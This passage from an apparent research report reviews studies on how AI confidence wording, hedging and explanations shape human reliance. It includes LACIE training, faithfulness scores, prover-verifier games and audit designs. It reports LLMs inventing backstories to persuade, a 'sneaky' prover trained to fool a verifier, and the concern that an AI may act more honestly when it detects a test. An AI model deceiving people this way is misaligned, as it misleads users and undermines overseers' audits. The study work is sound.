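The share of correct decisions rose from 52% to 69%. People rejected more wrong answers and accepted almost as many right ones, as they did with wording B compared with wording A. Some of the gain may come from the model declining to answer. In a larger automatic test, it gave no answer to 25% of questions after training, compared with less than 1% before.

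The trained model hedged more when it was wrong and often sounded more authoritative when it was right. When asked which month Pearl Harbor was attacked, it answered December with 100% confidence and explained, "Pearl Harbor. Duh." This tone is useful if the model reserves it for answers that are likely to be right, but it gives the listener no reason to believe the answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues note that users may also find the tone annoying.

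The training also did not penalise false details that supported a right answer. LLMs often invented a personal backstory, such as having seen a film in the cinema, to make an answer more convincing. The researchers ranked a right answer with an invented memory as highly as one with a true explanation, provided the listener accepted both.

### Rewarding honesty about confidence

Later methods reward a model for stating its own confidence accurately, whatever the reader concludes. They build on a measure from Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* For an answer that makes one claim,

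faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − confidence|.

Decisiveness is the probability a reader would assign to a claim based on its wording. Confidence is the share of repeated answers to the same question that do not contradict the claim. The claim's score is 1 minus the difference between the two. Suppose a model states flatly that someone was born in 1961, but 8 of 20 further answers give another year. The claim's decisiveness is 1 and its confidence is 0.6, so it scores 0.6. If a hedge lowered the decisiveness to 0.7, the claim would score 0.9.

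With an ordinary prompt, the models Yona and colleagues tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on an adjusted scale where a model that always sounds certain scores 0.5. Asking the models to hedge when uncertain raised the best score to 0.70.

Newer models had similar problems. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the models it tested, including GPT-5, did not express confidence reliably in words unless prompted to. On one set of factual questions, asking GPT-5-mini to hedge when uncertain raised the AUC of its wording from 0.57 to 0.67. The researchers also had online workers rate how confident thousands of hedged sentences sounded, then used the ratings to train a small model to hedge more reliably.

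*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) trained small open models mainly for faithfulness, rewarding them when the confidence score they gave each sentence matched the consistency of their repeated answers. Accuracy and calibration against the facts played smaller roles in the reward. The models also predicted how faithful their own scores were, and good answers counted for more when this prediction was accurate. Another LLM then turned the scores into hedges.

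On a revised version of the faithfulness scale, where 1 is perfect, the training raised Llama 3.1 8B from 0.60 to 0.82 and Qwen3 8B from 0.54 to 0.83. GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, even with prompts designed to make them express uncertainty. Human raters preferred the new hedges to those from an earlier training method more than 90% of the time, citing qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. But the raters did not use the hedges to make decisions.

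Faithfulness does not guarantee accuracy. A model that gives the same wrong date every time is faithful if it states that date with complete confidence. Training for faithfulness removes the incentive to persuade, but users still get no warning about mistakes that the model makes consistently.

### Rewarding explanations that a weaker checker can verify

An explanation can help with consistent mistakes if people can check its steps. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained an OpenAI model, the prover, to write such explanations for school maths problems. The prover earned rewards for convincing a much smaller model, the verifier, with right solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong solutions in its "sneaky" role. The researchers then trained the verifier to tell right solutions from wrong ones and repeated the process for several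 rounds. As the verifier got harder to fool, right solutions had to be clear enough for it to recognise.

The researchers then gave people 45 seconds to judge whether each solution was right. When training rewarded only correct answers, the model became more accurate, but people judged its solutions more slowly and less accurately. Late in training, many of its solutions were unintelligible even though the final answers were right. With the prover-verifier game, people judged the helpful solutions faster and more accurately in later rounds. By the end, they judged these solutions about as well as the model's original ones, and the model was right much more often than at the start.

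This clarity reduced accuracy, an effect the researchers call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) report in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* that the model solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% after training for correctness alone.

Kirchner and colleagues also rewarded the prover only for convincing the verifier, whether its solutions were right or wrong. In each round, the prover eventually learned to fool the verifier, and the researchers stopped when the prover got fewer than about 20% of the problems right. The verifier generally became harder to fool over the rounds, but people did not become significantly better at judging the solutions. The human test is weak evidence because it was a pilot with possible design flaws.

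Kim and Lee trained one model, the solver, to get the right answer, and a second, the translator, to rewrite its solution in a form that a smaller model could check. The translator almost always kept the solver's answer, so accuracy barely fell, from 57.0% for the solver alone to 56.9%. A model trained with a version of the original game scored only 22.3%, but they did not let that model reason before writing its solution, which could account for some of the gap. They also did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

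The translation may not show how the solver reached its answer. A checkable argument is still useful, as long as the developer does not present it as the AI's actual reasoning.

Both versions of the game need training problems with known answers, and they work best where an explanation can prove the answer step by step, as in maths. For predictions that nobody can verify in advance, such as whether a student will pass a course, a developer may have to rely on honest statements of uncertainty.

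### Learning when to help

An AI can also influence decisions by giving no help. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) describes a program trained to choose what help to give people picking the better of two exercise plans for fictional clients. The program could offer no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or a button that revealed both.

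The researchers recorded the decisions of 142 people who received different kinds of help at random. From these records, the program estimated which kind worked best in each situation, taking into account how much the person knew and how much they liked effortful thinking. When trained for accuracy, it tended to hide wrong recommendations and show right ones with an explanation.

In two tests, with 316 and 964 people, this led to more accurate decisions than always showing a recommendation and an explanation. In the first test, participants who liked effortful thinking were right 75% of the time with this help. Others who liked it but worked alone were right 59% of the time, and the AI was right 71.4% of the time.

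The researchers told the program whether each recommendation was right, which no real system would know. A system that knew this could simply correct its mistakes. A real system would have to rely on an estimate of its own uncertainty, and the benefit would shrink if that estimate did not separate right advice from wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also trained a version of the program to help people learn, and measured learning by how well people did later without help. Participants who disliked effortful thinking learned more with this version than with the one trained for accuracy, but only in the first test.

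The study also shows why users' trust would be a poor reward for training an AI. In the first test, people who trusted the AI more tended to overrely on it more, though this link was weaker among those who liked effortful thinking. Explanations without a recommendation led to the most overreliance, so leaving out the recommendation does not always make people think for themselves.

### Four checks

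An auditor could test a trained system in four ways.

| Check | What the auditor compares | Tried on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite frames | Decisions in matched groups that get the same advice in opposite wordings | Yes |
| Right and wrong advice | How often people follow each | Yes |
| Both frames | Decisions after one wording and after both together | Only proposed for AI advice |
| Disclosure | Whether decisions change once people learn why the AI chose its wording | Only proposed |

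"Only proposed" here means that none of the experiments discussed in this report ran the check.

Vicente and Matute described an AI as either "80% correct" or "20% wrong". Marusich and colleagues compared matched groups that read more or less persuasive explanations. In both experiments, the researchers chose the wordings. If an AI chooses its own words, an auditor could randomly assign people to see either the AI's wording or an opposite wording of the same facts. If the AI tailors its wording to each person, comparing two fixed wordings could miss the effect, because each might influence different people but produce the same average.

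The groups must also be large. If each person made one decision, an auditor would need about 1,090 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in agreement from 80% to 75%, or about 290 per group for a drop to 70%. Vicente and Matute's groups had 52 to 64 people, although each person made many decisions.

A gap between the groups shows that wording affects how people respond to advice. To check whether the wording helps, the auditor has to compare their responses to right and wrong advice. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested explanations of AI advice based on several kinds of data. Adding explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined recommendation, and by 3.8 points when it gave separate advice for each kind of data.

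When the advice was wrong, people overrode it and got the right answer 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not significant. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, although the earlier figures alone would suggest that they did.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let users inspect the analysis behind a chatbot's claims about data, with more promising results. In one experiment, people tended to rate correct claims as more accurate with citations than without explanations. In another, they tended to rate incorrect claims as less accurate with citations. Both experiments measured how accurate people thought the claims were, not whether they acted on them.

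In both experiments, the researchers could separate right from wrong advice only because they knew the answers. Users often don't know them, so they may not learn from experience that a system is misleading them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested this in repeated conversations. When participants didn't learn the right answers, an AI that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. Participants changed how much they relied on the AI only when they got explicit feedback. A developer therefore can't assume that users will notice and stop using a system that misleads them.

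For the third check, an auditor would randomly assign people to see either the AI's wording alone or both wordings in varied order. A large difference between the groups' decisions would suggest that the AI's choice of wording affected them. Leong and colleagues showed students both descriptions of a basketball player's record, but they were testing why framing works, not auditing an AI.

In the disclosure test, people would first make a decision. The auditor would then tell them why the AI chose its wording and let them change their minds. Some people would change their minds just because someone asked them to reconsider, so a second group should get the same chance without the disclosure. Suppose 90% of each group first accept a treatment. If 75% still accept it after the disclosure, compared with 87% in the second group, the disclosure accounts for a drop of 12 points.

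Such a drop would be evidence that the wording had influenced people in a way they did not endorse. But some might reject good advice because they resented the AI's tactics. People can also stick with a decision after disclosure while the wording still affects them. Tailored arguments worked on Rahman and colleagues' investors even though they had noticed the tailoring.

An AI might explain itself more honestly when it can tell that someone is testing it, so an audit should include ordinary conversations, used with the users' permission, as well as obvious tests.

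### Can simulated users replace people?

Testing every new wording on thousands of people is expensive, so developers may use LLMs in place of users. LACIE used an LLM as the listener during training, and Band and colleagues used a neural network as the reader. However, the AI may learn which words work on another model, and those words may not affect people the same way.

Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, compared 14 models with the human participants in five earlier studies of explanations. They argue that a simulated user can put explanations in the right order even if its scores are wrong, much as two inaccurate thermometers can still agree on which room is warmer. The order is certain to hold if

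|error for explanation 1 − error for explanation 2| < |human score for 1 − human score for 2|.

In one of the human studies, people who learned from one kind of explanation later answered 63.6% of questions correctly, compared with 61.4% for another kind. If a simulated user scored ten points too high on both, the order would stay the same, but if it scored one point too high on the first and four points too high on the second, the results would be 64.6% and 65.4%, and the developer would choose the wrong explanation.

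How closely models agreed with people varied between studies. GPT-5's average ratings of six ways to explain a recommendation correlated at 0.90 with human ratings. In another study, 70 healthcare professionals had used three kinds of explanation to improve an AI's training data. Twelve of the 14 models tended to rank the three kinds as humans did, but only five agreed clearly enough to rule out zero agreement.

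Framing is a harder case because Kenny and colleagues assume that the explanations clearly differ in kind. Two wordings of the same fact are nearly identical, and people may respond to them only slightly differently. Chandramouli and Gernand also found that models differ widely in how strongly they respond to gain and loss wording, so a developer could get very different estimates depending on which model played the user.

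*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) uses simulated users to repeat the REL-A.I. experiment on confident and hedged phrases. It cites earlier work that found that simulated users were unreliable stand-ins for people in tests of AI agents.

The two training studies that checked their results on people give mixed evidence on whether simulated readers respond as people do. Band and colleagues found that simulated and human readers gave similar results on trivia questions. In the LACIE study, the simulated listener correctly predicted that people would accept fewer wrong answers from the trained Mistral model. But it also predicted that the share of right answers accepted would fall from 76% to 55%, while among human judges it fell only from 84% to 81%. A developer who relied only on the simulation might have rejected training that worked well for people.
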